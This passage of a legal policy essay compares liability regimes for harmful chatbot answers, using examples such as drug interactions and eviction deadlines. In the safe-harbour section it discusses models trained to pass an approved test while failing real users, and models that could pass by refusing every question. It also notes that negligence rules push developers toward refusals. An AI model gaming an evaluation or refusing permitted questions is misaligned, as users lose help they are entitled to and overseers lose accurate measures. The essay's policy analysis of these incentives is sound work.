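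A legislature could apply one rule to all three. Nobody would then have to decide whether an answer was information or advice, and a developer could not lower its duty by making its chatbot sound less personal. The publisher rule would work badly because it gives the patient nothing, and so would strict liability, because it makes a developer pay for errors it could not have prevented. Ordinary negligence would work much better because reasonable care already varies with the danger. Under the same rule, a developer would have to take more care with answers about verapamil than with answers about the Berlin Wall. The main weakness of negligence is that developers learn what it required only after a jury has decided, which encourages them to refuse dangerous questions in the meantime.

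A legislature could instead write a statute whose duties rise as answers become more personal and mistakes more serious. Developers would then know in advance where to spend their money. This approach fits the older law, under which a pharmacist who knows about a patient's allergy owes more than one who does not. The difficulty is that the more personal answers are not always the ones where mistakes are more serious. "Do Paxlovid and verapamil interact?" is an impersonal question, but a wrong answer is dangerous. A request for a birthday poem can be intensely personal and almost harmless.

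The statute would work better if each scale governed a different duty. The seriousness of a mistake would determine how carefully the developer must check the facts, and the user's disclosures would determine whether the chatbot must apply those facts to her situation and ask for more details. The tenant who asked only how long people have to respond to an eviction claim should get the correct general rule and a warning to check her court papers. If she uploaded the papers, the chatbot should read the date on them. A developer could still discourage uploads to avoid the second duty, though it would lose the customers who want that service.

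A third option is a safe harbour, under which a developer whose model passed an approved test would not be liable for the model's remaining errors. The best argument for it is that it would give every developer a reason to test, and would protect careful developers from being wrongly held liable, so their models could keep answering questions.

If the law protects developers whose models pass a test, developers will train their models to pass it. Bean and colleagues found that simulated patients did far better with chatbots than real people did, so a test that used only simulations could protect the developer of a system that fails its users. Under the AI LEAD Act, a product that broke a safety rule would count as defective, while compliance would be evidence in the developer's favour that a court could still find insufficient. A legislature that wanted to offer more protection should at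 least limit it to the risks and model version that were tested. It should also count wrongful refusals as failures, so that a model can't pass by refusing every question, and withdraw the protection from a developer that knew of the error at issue.

The fourth option is to guarantee that money is available. Compulsory insurance would help a patient injured by a start-up with no assets, but an insurer pays only what its customer legally owes, so insurance works only if one of the other rules makes the company liable. A compensation fund can pay even if the company is not liable. The United States has had one for vaccine injuries since the 1980s, funded by a tax on each dose. A claimant whose injury appears on an official table, and began within the listed time, does not have to prove that the vaccine caused it.

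A chatbot fund could not copy that table easily, because a wrong answer can lead to almost any injury. The transcript would show what the chatbot said, but someone would still have to decide whether the patient acted on it. The fund would also be expensive. In the earlier example, with one answer in 1,000 wrong, a million answers about drugs caused ten injuries of $100,000 each. Covering them would take a levy of $1 on each of those answers, but the developer earns only one cent per answer. If only one answer in 1,000 concerned drugs, a levy on every answer would be an affordable tenth of a cent, but the student asking about Berlin would be helping to pay for the patient's hip injury. A flat levy would also give the developer no reason to fix the error.

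| | The drug | The court deadline | The historical date |
|---|---|---|---|
| One negligence rule | Developer pays if a worthwhile precaution would have caught the error | Same test, but courts are slower to compensate financial loss | No loss worth suing over |
| Duties that rise with personalization and stakes | Developer must check the pair and ask about other medicines | Developer must give the right general rule, and read the date if the tenant supplies her papers | No more than a publisher owes |
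| Safe harbour | Patient gets nothing if the model passed a test on drug interactions | Ordinary law applies unless the test covers deadlines | Nobody is likely to test it |
| Compulsory insurance | Insurer pays if the developer is liable | Same | Nothing |
| Compensation fund | Fund pays without proof of carelessness | Nothing, if the fund covers only bodily injury | Nothing |

### Who sets the standard?

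Every option except a fund requires someone to decide how good an answer has to be. Under ordinary negligence law, a jury usually decides, with help from expert witnesses on technical questions. Juries can deal with a new technology without waiting for anyone to write a rule. But a jury sees only one injured patient and her transcript, not the people who started Paxlovid in time because the same chatbot was less cautious. Two juries may also disagree about the same model.

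Professional bodies know what a good answer looks like, and malpractice law already relies heavily on what competent practitioners do. But these bodies also compete with chatbots. The New York County Lawyers' Association went to court over Dacey's book, and a bar association that set the standard for legal chatbots might conclude that none could meet it. California's licensing boards avoid much of this danger because their limited power lets them police false credentials but not judge the advice.

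A regulator could demand a developer's test results and ask every model the same questions, which neither a jury nor a professional body can easily do. But it would be slow, and developers change their models every few months. It would also tend to be cautious, because the public blames a regulator for an injury it allowed and seldom notices the help it prevented.

Pharmacists and doctors could list the drug interactions that a chatbot must never miss and the needless warnings that frighten people off treatment. A regulator could then test each major model against the list and publish the results. In the patient's case, the list would settle what the answer should have been, and the test would show how often the model got it wrong. The jury would still have to decide whether the developer acted soon enough after learning of the problem.
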